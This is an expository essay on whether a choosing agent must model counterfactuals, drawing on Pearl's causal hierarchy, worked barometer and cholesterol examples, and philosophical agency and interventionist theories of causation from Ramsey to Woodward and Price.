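# Causal reasoning, choice and goals: whether an agent must model counterfactuals

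## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, under a condition that may not hold. Examples are "If I took the earlier train, I would arrive by noon" and "If the driver had braked sooner, the car would have stopped in time." Philosophers have used counterfactuals to analyse causation and rational choice, and psychologists study how people and other animals reason with them. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have calculated the probabilities of counterfactuals from mathematical models of cause and effect.

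Counterfactuals also bear on what it takes to be an agent, meaning anything that selects its acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. A traveller deciding between two trains compares two journeys but will make at most one of them, so the decision depends partly on what a journey that never happens would have been like. This seems to imply that anything that pursues goals by choosing must be able to work out the consequences of acts it will never perform. Whether it does depends on what "counterfactual" and "must" mean.

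### An argument in four premises

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. To choose is to compare options, and all but one of them will not happen.
2. Comparing options requires working out what would follow from each.
3. Working that out requires a causal model with a variable that the agent treats as settable, namely its own act.
4. The same operation, applied to a variable other than one's own act, is imagining.

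If all four hold, an agent that chooses must model counterfactuals, and with that ability it already has the core of imagination.

In the first premise, an option is an act that the agent treats as available while deciding. The agent does not yet know which option it will take, so none of them contradicts anything it knows. The question "What would happen if I did this?", asked before acting, is about a *prospective counterfactual*. A *retrospective counterfactual* concerns what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen.

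The standard formula for rational choice has the second premise built into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, writes the expected utility of an option x as

EU(x) = Σ P_x(y) · U(y), summed over all outcomes y,

where U(y) is how much the agent values outcome y, and P_x(y) is the probability that y would come about if the agent did x. Each option has its own P_x, so nobody can evaluate the formula without a prospective counterfactual for every option on the list. But the formula is a standard for what a rational agent should maximise. It leaves open whether everything that behaves sensibly gets there by this calculation. An animal or a program could keep a running score of how good each act has been, without representing what the act leads to (model-free learning), and simply repeat the act with the best score.

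The third premise assumes a good deal. Cohen (2022) points out that the established frameworks for causal modelling give no guidance on which variables to use or which behaviours count as setting a variable. Human experts normally supply both, but an agent that learns about the world on its own has to work them out before it can use these frameworks.

On the fourth premise, Pearl discusses the sentence "She would have been hired had she not been a female". It is hard to picture a physical act that would change the applicant's sex, yet he evaluates the sentence with the same formal step he uses for acts. He considers this extension fairly safe because he thinks people interpret both kinds of sentence through "the same mental machinery". He makes this psychological claim in passing, without experimental support.

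### The barometer

Ordinary conditional probability is the wrong substitute for P_x. Pearl observes that an agent who used it would tamper with barometers to avert storms. He gives no figures, but the mistake is easier to follow with some.

Suppose atmospheric pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer's needle reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others.

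Pressure, needle and storm are the *variables* here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a variable as something that can take different values. Each variable here has two: low or normal pressure, a low or high needle, and storm or no storm. A *causal model* adds arrows from causes to effects and a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. One arrow runs from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none connects needle and storm. The needle and the storm are correlated only because they share a cause, which is called a *confounder*.

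Over 1,000 days, the needle reads low on 285 of the 300 low-pressure days and 35 of the other 700, for a total of 320 days. Storms come on 80% of the 285 and 10% of the 35, or about 231 days. The probability of a storm when the needle is low is therefore 231/320, or about 0.72. When the needle is high, it is about 0.12. Anyone who treats these probabilities as the effects of moving the needle will conclude that pushing it up prevents most storms.

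If someone holds the needle at low by hand every day, that is an *intervention*, written do(needle = low). To represent it, we replace the rule by which pressure moves the needle with "needle = low" and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Pearl calls this "mini-surgery". Pressure is still low on 300 of the 1,000 days, so storms still come on 240 of those days and on 70 of the rest, and the probability of a storm is 0.31. It is also 0.31 if the needle is forced to high or left alone. The needle is a good sign of storms but not a *handle*, a variable that an agent can set to change something else. Pressure would be a handle if anyone could set it, since holding it at normal would reduce storms to 10% of days.

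An intervention need not be carried out by a person. Modern theories that define causes by what one could do with them treat an intervention as a certain kind of causal process that has "no essential connection with human action" (*Causation and Manipulability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

A century of paired records of needles and storms would make the 0.72 more precise but would not lead anyone to 0.31. The diagram makes that step possible. Someone who knows that pressure drives both, and who has records of pressure too, can take the storm rate at each level of pressure, weight it by how often that level occurs, and get 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31 without ever having touched a needle. The main attraction of the third premise is that an agent with a causal model can evaluate an act that neither it nor anyone else has tried.

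The confusion only wastes effort in the barometer case, but it can also lead someone to choose the worse option. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients, who would not recover on either treatment, and treatment 1 to everyone else. If treatment 1 actually lowers the overall recovery rate by 10 percentage points, the clinic's records show that none of the patients on treatment 0 recovered, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 30%. Treatment 1 looks better in the records because the physicians assign treatments by age.

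### Seeing, doing and looking back

Yesterday it stormed. Would it have stormed if someone had forced the needle to high?

The storm would certainly still have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a three-step method for such questions. The first step is to update the model on what happened. The storm raises the probability that pressure was low from 0.30 to 0.77, and it is also evidence about the storm's other causes, such as that day's humidity. The second step is to perform the surgery on the needle. The third is to recompute the storm with the day's other conditions as they were. The surgery changes none of the storm's causes, so the storm still occurs.

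The order of the steps matters, and so does keeping the evidence about that particular day. Someone who updated only the pressure and then drew the weather afresh would get 0.64, which is the chance of a storm on some other day with the same odds of low pressure, not on the day in question.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The needle reads low. How likely is a storm? | 0.72 |
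| Doing | If someone forces the needle to low, how likely is a storm? | 0.31 |
| Retrospective counterfactual | It stormed. Would it have stormed had someone forced the needle to high? | Yes, with probability 1 |

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) places these in a three-level hierarchy and labels the levels association, intervention and counterfactuals. His use of "counterfactual" is narrower than the one in the four premises, which can mislead a reader. He reserves the word for the top level, which includes "What if I had acted differently?", and puts "What if I do X?" under intervention. In the premises, the word covers both questions, the first retrospective and the second prospective. Pearl also links "imagining" to the top level, although a person who pictures what a tax cut would do next year is imagining too,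 and needs only the intervention level.

The premises concern only doing. The gap between doing and looking back is wide, although it is hard to see in the barometer example. We could be certain of the answer there only because no arrow runs from needle to storm. Pearl notes that a retrospective question generally requires the model's full equations or some property of them, and the missing arrow is such a property. Where an arrow does exist, experiments usually don't settle the answer.

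The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Ted, who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11% of those exposed develop the disease, compared with 6% of those not exposed. Given only these percentages, the probability that Ted would have escaped cancer without the asbestos could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1. It is 5/11, or about 0.45, if 6 people in every 100 develop cancer regardless of exposure and exposure adds 5 more. It is 1 if all 11 owe their cancer to the asbestos, while a different 6 would develop it only if they were *not* exposed. The second case is odd, but both fit the percentages exactly. The barometer model leaves the same kind of uncertainty for questions about pressure. Given a storm on a low-pressure day, the probability that it would also have come at normal pressure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.125.

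In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost all causal models, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. "Almost all" means that if one drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. One exception is a lamp that simply copies the state of its switch, where observing and flipping the switch is enough to answer every retrospective question about the lamp. The theorem also does not rule out answering higher-level questions with additional information, such as the diagram that the barometer calculation combined with observations.

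So an agent that learned the effects of all its acts by trying them usually still couldn't say what would have happened had it acted otherwise on a particular occasion. A second example from Bareinboim and colleagues suggests that this often doesn't make it worse at choosing. In their model, 25% of patients survive if everyone gets a drug and 40% survive if nobody does, so the drug is harmful on average. But physicians prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom found only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died with it. These retrospective figures support the physicians' decisions.

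But a physician deciding how to treat the next patient doesn't need these retrospective figures. The same model can be used to calculate the drug's effect on patients with and without the symptom. Among patients with the symptom, all survive if they take the drug and 70% survive if they don't. Among those without it, about 2% survive if they take the drug and 31% if they don't. Both comparisons belong to the level of doing, and they are enough to choose the right treatment. The retrospective figures help judge past decisions, which matters for blame and credit and possibly for learning.

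The border between the two levels is not entirely fixed. Park and Lee study settings in which an experimenter can feed different versions of one input to different parts of the same case, as when two reviewers of a single job application see different names on it. An agent can then test and act on some quantities from the top level. They caution that a counterfactual one can define mathematically "need not be experimentally available".

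### Three readings of "must"

Some authors require agents to reason at the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. The philosopher Caterina Moruzzi argues in *Climbing the Ladder* that a system must be capable of counterfactual reasoning, in this top-level sense, before anyone should attribute agency to it. Her conclusion follows partly from her early decision to define an agent as something that occupies the top level. Her main example also mixes questions from different levels. Bob, who wants to lose weight, asks whether he would lose weight if he cycled, and whether he would have gained it had he eaten less on holiday in Italy. The cycling question is the one that helps him choose, and a causal model at the level of doing can handle it because it is about an act he has not yet tried.

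Any claim that an agent must model counterfactuals is ambiguous in another way. For example, a fisherman might stay ashore when his barometer reads low and never tamper with the needle.

He may only behave as if he had a causal model. His father taught him both habits and he has never wondered about either, but he acts like someone who had worked out the 0.72 and the 0.31. This is a weak claim, because behaviour in one setting fits many models. A man who believed that the needle controlled the weather, but that touching it brought bad luck, would act the same way.

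An observer may be able to *recover* a model from the fisherman. Suppose he keeps making good decisions after someone jams the barometer, after he moves to a coast where storms are rarer, and after the cost of a lost day at sea doubles. An observer who recorded enough of these decisions could work out that the needle follows the pressure, and roughly how often storms come at each pressure. The fisherman must then have this information in some form, but it does not follow that he consults it as a model, with a variable that he sets in thought.

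Or he may *use* a model when he decides. He considers moving the needle, works out that the storm would come anyway, and so leaves the needle alone. We can test for this by changing his reasoning and seeing whether he acts differently. If someone persuades him that the needle drives the weather, he should reach for it. Using a model does not guarantee success. A fisherman with a false model uses it just as much as one with a true model, and will do worse than the man who merely follows his father's rules.

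The four-premise argument needs the last reading, because its second and third premises describe something an agent does while choosing. That reading is also the hardest to find evidence for. Good performance in one setting supports the as-if reading, and good performance across many changed settings can support recovery, but showing use requires some access to how the agent chooses its act.

The results in the following sections differ in two ways. The first is whether they concern prospective or retrospective counterfactuals. The second is whether they show that an agent acts as if it had a model, that one can recover a model from the agent, or that the agent uses one. If a theorem showed that every sufficiently competent agent's choices reveal the effects of its acts, then one could recover a model for prospective counterfactuals from such an agent. The theorem would not show whether the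 agent ever uses such a model, or whether it could answer retrospective questions, such as one about yesterday's storm.

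## Causes as handles, interventions and the choice of variables, 1929 to 2022

The third premise of the argument is that anyone who compares options needs a causal model in which their own act is a variable they can set. From the 1920s on, a minority of philosophers reversed this dependence, holding that people have a notion of cause because they act, and that a cause is, roughly, something one could use to bring about its effect. If they are right, the third premise is nearly true by definition, since knowing causes is knowing what acts can achieve. But if causes exist whether or not anybody acts, an agent's own act is one variable among many, and the agent has to find out how it relates to the others.

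### Deliberation, handles and recipes

Part of the idea's appeal is that it answers a doubt about whether the notion of cause is useful. In the 18th century David Hume found nothing in experience that links a cause to its effect, except that one regularly follows the other. Regular succession is not enough for causation, because day regularly follows night but night does not cause day. In 1912 Bertrand Russell argued that advanced sciences had stopped looking for causes. The equations for bodies moving under gravity let an astronomer work out earlier positions from later ones as easily as the reverse, and nothing in them marks one position as the cause and the other as the effect. *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020) describes how some philosophers tried to defend the notion by tying it to human action.

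In *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript of 1929, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey treated a law of nature as a rule for judging. Someone who accepts the law that all Fs are Gs is ready to regard the next F they meet as a G. He thought that the general difference between cause and effect arises when a person deliberates, "tracing the different consequences of our possible actions". He similarly described the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. For example, a traveller choosing between two trains can find out whether yesterday's train ran late before she decides, but not where she will be at noon.

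Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, gives two examples of what people would lose if they followed Russell and dropped causes. In Melanesia during the Second World War, the construction of airstrips was correlated with deliveries of clothing and medicine. People who built mock airstrips got no deliveries, because airstrips and deliveries had been correlated only through a common cause. (Eagle notes that the real anthropological story is more complex.) Mosquito nets are correlated with lower rates of childhood malaria, and putting up more nets does lower those rates. Both correlations are strong, but only the second can guide action. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that people need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

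In 1940 the philosopher of history R. G. Collingwood had given the idea its most literal form. In practical sciences such as medicine and engineering, he held, a "cause" is something people can produce or prevent, and thereby produce or prevent something else. Strandin describes such causes as handles. Any event depends on many conditions, and for Collingwood its cause, for a given person, is the condition that person can control. So a villager who can hang a net and an engineer who can drain a marsh could name different causes of the same malaria outbreak, and for a visitor who can do neither, the outbreak has no cause. Collingwood thought a cause that nobody could control was a contradiction in terms, and that doctors would denounce as a sham any supposed discovery of a disease's cause that did not bring a treatment with it. Strandin objects that this leaves no room for untreatable genetic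 causes, which surely exist.

Douglas Gasking kept the link with action in *Causation and Recipes* (1955) but dropped the relativity to individuals. He was interested in the direction of causation. Iron glows at 1,000°C, and the heat and the glow arrive together, so we can't tell from their timing which causes the other. But people have a general recipe for making things hot, which is to put them on a fire. This makes iron glow, but it doesn't make everything glow, and people have no general recipe for that. They make iron glow *by* making it hot, so the heat is the cause. Gasking accepted that if people could instead make anything glow, and doing so happened to heat iron, they would call the glow the cause of the heat.

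Strandin put Gasking's account into logical form and found that it fails. On his reconstruction, heat causes glowing in iron if some method makes iron glow, every such method heats whatever people use it on, and no method makes everything glow. These conditions do distinguish cause from effect, but they require a general method for producing every cause and rule out one for producing any effect, so nothing could be both a cause and an effect. For example, if fire heated iron until it glowed, the glow could not then light up the wall. The physics is also wrong, since any object glows if it gets hot enough without being destroyed first, and a light-emitting diode glows without being hot.

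The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more cautious version in 1971, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Early Version of an Agency Theory*. For von Wright, to say that p is the cause of q is to say that I could bring about q *if* I could do p. Because of the "if", a person can call something a cause without being able to do it. The "if" also makes the account counterfactual and prospective, since it concerns what an act would achieve.

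### Agent probabilities and the standard objections

Peter Menzies and Huw Price added probabilities in 1993. On their definition, A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. To say when a means is effective they introduced *agent probabilities*. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would hold if someone chose to bring A about, as a free act with no earlier history. A causes B if

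P(B | a free act brings about A) > P(B).

If the two sides are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious, like the one between the barometer needle and storms.

Menzies and Price defended this definition by comparing causation with colour. On one common view, a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. The concept of red then refers to observers, but tomatoes are still red. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, explains that he and Menzies took the concept of cause to refer to agents in the same way, and meant the comparison to answer the usual objections.

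One of these is that the definition is circular, because bringing something about is already a way of causing it. Von Wright had replied that an action does not cause its result, since the result is part of the action. If the window stays shut, nobody has opened it. Collingwood had said much the same about a light switch, that the finger movements are the turning of the switch and not a means to it. This removes one causal term from the definition, but an arm still has to push the window, and pushing seems to be a kind of causing.

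Menzies and Price replied differently, arguing that everyone has experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. They thought one could define "bringing about" by pointing to such episodes, just as one teaches "looks red" by showing someone red things. Price has since given up trying to define causation and wants instead to explain how creatures in our situation came to think and speak in causal terms. The explanation may use causal language, provided that the creatures it describes didn't need such language to begin thinking causally. Our ancestors had to be agents, Price writes, but "they don't need to think of themselves as agents".

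This last remark counts against a strong reading of the four-premise argument. If causal concepts grew out of practice, some creatures must have acted successfully before they had any concept of their acts as causes. But Price supports the remark with an imagined history of proto-humans, and experiments would have to show whether real animals or infants act successfully without such a concept.

Causes that nobody can manipulate are a harder problem. Gasking discussed a rise in sea level caused by melting polar ice, and said that people can produce events of the same *sort*, for example by melting ice in a bucket. Von Wright broke the destruction of Pompeii down into smaller steps. Nobody can make Vesuvius erupt, but people know from experience that a stone falling on a man's head kills him, and that a roof collapses under a heavy enough load. Menzies and Price considered the 1989 San Francisco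 earthquake. Seismologists can move plates in a simulation, and if the real plates resemble the simulated ones in their intrinsic, non-causal features, we may infer that friction between the real plates caused the earthquake.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entries on these theories and is also one of their main critics. He objects that the appeal to resemblance fails because small models often look like the real thing but leave out processes that matter only at full size. A good model is one in which the same *causal* processes are at work, so the account relies on the notion it was meant to explain. The encyclopedia makes the same point about galaxies. Their attraction and a stone's fall have a law of gravity in common, which doesn't involve any experience of agency.

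Price answers that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes that causes operate inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where no one will ever intervene. Either some non-causal similarity justifies that belief or general principles of scientific inference do, and Menzies and Price can appeal to whichever it is. This is a fair reply to the charge that agency theories are worse off than Woodward's, but it doesn't show that acting helps us understand causes in the sun.

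Someone who learned the notion of cause by acting can apply it to a world without agents, which addresses the worry that there would be no causes without people. Colour is a good comparison. Sunsets were red before anything could see them, because we apply our own standard of redness when we describe that time.

### Interventions that need no agent

Woodward's main objection is that a definition of causation should not be based on free acts. Suppose an experimenter looks up the atmospheric pressure each morning and freely chooses to set the barometer needle to match. The needle's position is still correlated with storms, so the definition wrongly counts it as a cause of storms. Requiring that the act be uncorrelated with the other causes of the needle's position would exclude this case, but it would not exclude that of a doctor who freely gives patients a useless drug and whose attention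 makes them feel better. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the drug has no effect.

What matters is how the act is connected to everything else, so Woodward replaces the free act with an *intervention*, defined by four conditions. Let X be the variable in question, Y its possible effect, and I whatever changes X. The right-hand column gives examples of how a drug trial could break each condition.

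| Condition | How a drug trial could break it |
|---|---|
| I is the only thing that determines X | Some patients in the untreated group buy the drug themselves |
| I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X | Being under treatment cheers patients up, and this speeds recovery |
| No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X | The doctor unknowingly picks the healthier patients for treatment |
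| I leaves the other causes of Y as they were | In the same week, by chance, the treated ward gets better food |

X causes Y, in the broadest sense, if some intervention on X would change Y. The conditions for an intervention don't require people, freedom or purposes, so a landslide that blocks one of two similar streams could be an intervention on the flow of water. A careless experiment might not meet the conditions.

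This definition is openly circular, because its conditions mention causes. Woodward replies that they never mention the link between X and Y. To check them, one needs to know how the treatment was assigned and what else affects recovery, but not whether the drug works. If that were not possible, nobody could learn anything from an experiment. Strandin argues that Woodward's theory is still viciously circular as a definition of causation, and that repaired versions of earlier agency theories would be too. But he thinks part of the theory can explain why people learn more about causes by manipulating things than by watching. That part matters most to the question of what agents need, because an agent has to discover causes but doesn't have to define causation.

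Woodward's account also works better for causes that no one can manipulate. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but it may be physically impossible to intervene on it, since any body massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the oceans directly and so break the second condition. Woodward replies that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if something changed the moon's pull and nothing else. In his view, having a good theory that lets us work this out is enough, whether or not any physical process could make the change.

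Agency theories also have difficulty with single past events, according to *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018), which argues that Price's account cannot explain all the causal claims people make about them. Interventions can handle at least some of these claims. Suppose one gunman kills a man, and a second gunman would have done so if the first had not fired. The death did not depend on the first shot, because the man would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second gunman did not fire, and vary whether the first one does, the death does depend on the first shot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this method handles many of the standard puzzle cases, but not all. The method requires a counterfactual about the past that sets two variables at once, which no one has to work out when deciding what to do next.

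### How much of causation depends on the agent

In *Making Things Happen* (2003) Woodward accepted that people acquired their notion of cause because they can manipulate things. But he insisted that the relations they discovered by doing so would hold even if nobody could manipulate anything, or if nobody existed. To deny this, he wrote, would be to credit human beings with god-like powers. He thought Menzies and Price's view too subjective, and argued against such views on evolutionary grounds. If the world contained only correlations and people projected the rest onto it, the effort that humans and other animals put into telling causes from correlations would be wasted.

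In a reply written in 2014 and published in 2017, Price argues that a concept can depend on our situation and still be about real things. His favourite example is "foreigner". Foreigners exist, and we can count them and be wrong about them. Yet people across the border apply the same word to us, and neither side is mistaken. "Here" and "now" also depend on the speaker, and no one finds it puzzling that creatures who have to act at a particular place and time came to use them.

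To show that "cause" is like this, Price has to find agents who would apply it differently and be no less right. He begins with deliberation. Anyone deciding what to do divides facts into those the decision may settle and those they take as fixed. The first group includes what the agent controls directly and what it can achieve through that. The second must include whatever the agent knows or could find out before choosing. I can't regard it as known that I will take the early train and also regard it as up to me. On this picture, to intervene is to move something from the first group to the second.

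Agents who drew the division differently would disagree about causes. Price imagines beings in a region of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow of time points the other way. Our past is open to them, and they would call our effects causes. He also imagines a distant region that we could reach through either of two wormholes. Clocks sent through one would run in the opposite direction to clocks sent through the other. What we could manipulate there, and how, would depend on which wormhole we took.

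Price knows that such cases sound like science fiction, so he adds an everyday one from Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody calls the stranger's absence a cause of the death, because nobody regards the visit as a serious possibility. Woodward concedes that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective, and Price sees it as an ordinary example of the same relativity.

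The everyday case seems weaker than Price suggests. Two people who disagree about whether to call the stranger's absence a cause can agree that the patient would have lived if the stranger had come with antibiotics. Like Collingwood's villager and engineer, they disagree only about which dependencies deserve a mention. Only the time-reversed agents, of which there are no known examples, disagree about what depends on what. Ordinary agents, who all remember the past and act towards the future, would share the same causal relations on either view.

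Price concedes the main technical point, that free acts can mislead and that the idea of an intervention is needed to correct them. He compares this to learning that a tie which looks green under the shop's lamps may be blue in daylight. People start by trusting their acts, as they trust their eyes, and learn when not to. Price and Woodward still disagree about whether action explains intervention or the reverse. Price starts from acting and reaches interventions by correcting it, while Woodward regards human acts as events that sometimes qualify as interventions.

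They agree that an agent can learn what its acts cause without representing the four conditions. Woodward does not believe that most people have these conditions in mind. In a 2007 paper that Price quotes at length, he suggests that humans, and perhaps some animals, behave by default as if their voluntary acts were interventions, and tend to take whatever follows shortly afterwards as an effect. Someone in an unfamiliar house who flips a switch and sees a light go on will usually be right to think the switch controls the light. The habit works because voluntary acts often do meet the conditions.

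Woodward also distinguishes agents by how much they grasp. An egocentric agent learns, or behaves as if it had learned, only that its own manipulations have regular effects. A more advanced agent grasps that the same relation holds when others act. An agent with a fully causal viewpoint grasps that the relation can also hold in nature with no agent involved, so that wind shaking a branch brings down fruit just as a hand does. An egocentric agent could compare its own options, which is all the first two premises require. The fourth premise requires more, because it extends this ability to variables other than the agent's own act.

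### One value, several ways of setting it

Woodward's conditions assume that someone has already chosen the variables. Whether an act counts as an intervention on X depends on what else affects Y, and therefore on which other variables are in the model. The choice of variables in turn depends on what can be set.

Some variables are unsuitable as causes because the idea of changing them makes no sense. One could define a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven, but nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard. The encyclopedia contrasts two views of intervention. On the first, an intervention just formally replaces one equation with another, so we can set "animal" to kitten and conclude that being a kitten causes warm blood. On the second, an intervention must be possible at least in the sense that someone can describe it coherently, so the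 claim has no clear meaning and we should look for genes and biochemical pathways instead.

Several statisticians, including Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, have taken the stricter view that only something that can be manipulated can be a cause, and have applied it to race and gender. They distrust claims like the one in Pearl's example, that an applicant would have been hired had she not been female. An experimenter can avoid the difficulty by showing reviewers the same application under different names, since names are easy to change, but the experiment then measures the effect of the name rather than of race or gender itself.

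A variable can also fail because there are too many ways to change it. Spirtes and Scheines discussed the standard example, total cholesterol, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease, while HDL is associated with less of it. Whether HDL itself protects anyone is disputed, but the example requires only that LDL and HDL have different effects.

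Some invented numbers make the problem visible. Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is

risk = 5 + 0.05 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL.

With LDL at 130 and HDL at 50, the total is 180 and the risk is 6.5%. Raising the total to 200 makes the risk 7.5% if a change of diet adds 20 to LDL, but 4.5% if a drug adds 20 to HDL. Other mixtures give other risks, and adding twice as much LDL as HDL leaves the risk at 6.5%. So do(total = 200) has no definite effect on the risk.

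Records would not show this. Suppose that when one person's total is 20 higher than another's, 16 of the difference is usually LDL and 4 is HDL. Then a total that is 20 higher goes with a risk that is 0.4 points higher, and total cholesterol is a useful warning sign as long as the usual mixture persists. The problem does not come from a confounder, as it does with the barometer needle, so randomisation does not help. Two perfectly run trials could each raise the total by 20, yet risk would rise by 1 point in the trial that used the diet and fall by 2 points in the trial that used the drug.

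A "what if" question about a variable has a definite answer only when every available way of setting the variable to a given value has the same effect on whatever the agent cares about. Whether this holds can depend on which treatments exist. If the only treatment always added three units of LDL for each unit of HDL, this patient's total could reach 200 in just one way, and the risk would be 6.75%. Total cholesterol would then be a good handle until someone invented a treatment that changed LDL and HDL in a different ratio.

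Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this into a general condition on pairs of models. One model is detailed and the other is coarse. A function τ (tau) translates each detailed state into a coarse one, such as LDL and HDL into their total. A second function ω (omega) translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. The models are consistent if, for every allowed intervention i,

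τ(P_do(i)) = Q_do(ω(i)),

where P_do(i) is the distribution of outcomes that the detailed model gives under i, Q_do(ω(i)) is the distribution that the coarse model gives under the translated intervention, and τ on the left translates the detailed outcomes. In words, it must make no difference whether one intervenes on the detailed model and then summarises the result, or summarises first and then intervenes on the coarse model.

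In the example, setting LDL to 150 with HDL at 50 and setting HDL to 70 with LDL at 130 both translate into do(total = 200). The detailed model gives risks of 7.5% and 4.5% for these two interventions, but any coarse model of total cholesterol and risk can give only one risk for do(total = 200), so it cannot match both. Keeping LDL and HDL as separate variables or allowing fewer interventions, as in the single-treatment case, can restore consistency. The definition does not specify which interventions are allowed, so two agents who can make different interventions may need different coarse models of the same body.

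Adding a handle can also reveal a cause. Suppose each hour of exercise directly takes 1 unit off someone's weight but also adds 2 units of appetite, each of which adds half a unit of weight. The two effects cancel, so a person who can control only exercise will find that it doesn't change their weight, while someone who can also hold appetite fixed will find that exercise reduces it. The encyclopedia calls exercise in such cases a direct cause of weight but not a net cause. For an agent, the difference depends on whether it can also set appetite.

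### Starting from what an agent can do

Eagle describes a variable as a way of sorting possible outcomes into classes whose members agree on its value. Outcomes can be sorted in vastly many ways, and he explains why the useful variables concern small regions of space and time. According to relativity, what happens at a point depends on the state of a whole slice through its past, which includes everything that could reach it at up to the speed of light. Any part of the slice that we leave out might contain something that interferes. No one can set the whole slice, so it is useless as a handle. A mosquito net blocks a mosquito only if nothing tears the net, and physics alone gives no reason to ignore that possibility. People choose local variables and assume that the surroundings will not interfere, because this suits creatures that can act only on what is near them.

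An agent that learns on its own has no expert to make these choices for it. Cohen's 2022 framework therefore begins with actions, whereas the usual approach begins with variables. It describes an action as a transformation that takes each possible state of the world to another state. Pressing a switch or carrying out a long routine can be such a transformation. The framework then treats variables as features of the state, and a mechanism as a way of predicting one feature from others that stays correct when the agent acts. An action is a surgical intervention on a variable if it overrides that variable's mechanism and leaves the rest intact. Many actions do not meet this condition. For example, a kick that moves the barometer needle may also break the case, and an agent would have to learn a more delicate movement before it could intervene on the needle alone.

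The order matters even in a simple circuit. Across a resistor of 10 ohms, the voltage always equals the current times 10, and this equation has no direction. If the supply holds the voltage at 5 volts, a current of 0.5 amperes flows, and doubling the resistance halves the current. If the supply instead holds the current at 0.5 amperes, doubling the resistance raises the voltage from 5 to 10 volts. An engineer with the first supply sets the voltage to control the current, while an engineer with the second sets the current to control the voltage.

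This case seems to resemble Price's time-reversed agents, since the two engineers draw opposite arrows and neither is wrong. But Woodward could answer that they have two different circuits. Once the model includes the supply, anyone can agree on the arrows in both circuits, including a third engineer who owns neither. The equation lacked a direction because it described only part of the system. What an agent can do determines which system the agent is part of, and this is a weaker dependence on the agent than Price wants.

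Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans side with Price in *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*. They describe a minimal physical system that learns causes, made up of sensors, actuators (parts that act on the surroundings) and a learning machine. A supply of energy keeps the system far from thermal equilibrium, and its operation is irreversible. The learning machine uses feedback to change its internal state until that state captures how the sensor records depend on the actuator records. They argue that the machine's error rate is lowest when it dissipates the least power, so thermodynamics drives the learning. They identify causal relations with relations among the agent's internal states. All machines with the same hardware in the same environment learn the same relations, so these do not vary from one individual to the next.

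This is a theoretical model, and one can accept it without accepting that causal relations are nothing more than the machine's internal states. A critic like Woodward would say that the machine has learned about a relation that already existed. But the model does suggest that an agent needs little to begin learning about causes. In Woodward's terms, the machine is an egocentric agent, one that learns only what its own actuators do. It also doesn't have to choose variables, because its hardware fixes what it can set and what it can register. An agent with cameras and hands, whose movements can combine in countless ways, would have to find useful groupings for itself.

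### Counterfactuals without variables

People discussed what would have happened long before anyone drew a causal diagram, and the best-known philosophical theory of counterfactuals, David Lewis's, uses whole possible worlds instead of variables. In this theory, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. Lewis ranked several criteria for similarity, starting with avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Usually, the closest world is just like ours until shortly before A, when a small "miracle" brings A about. According to the encyclopedia, this miracle works much like an intervention, because it changes A without changing A's earlier causes.

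The two methods can give different answers when a condition can hold in more than one way. Suppose a patient's total cholesterol is 200, with LDL at 150 and HDL at 50, and her risk is 7.5%. On Lewis's theory, the sentence "If her total were between 190 and 210, her risk would be 7.5%" is true, because the condition already holds in our world and no world is more similar to ours than ours is. On the interventionist reading it is false, because her risk would not be 7.5% for *every* way of putting the total in that range. The interventionist reading is safer for a doctor, who may be about to use a drug that would bring the total into that range with different levels of LDL and HDL.

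A defender of Lewis can reply that the doctor should instead ask what would happen if she prescribed this drug. In the closest worlds where she prescribes it, the drug does what it actually does, so she gets the right answer without anyone having to define total cholesterol. Price's description of deliberation requires no more than this, since its options are propositions that the agent can decide to make true. So the third premise is too strong if it means that an agent must divide the world into variables before it can compare options. A list of possible acts, with some way of working out what follows from each, would be enough.

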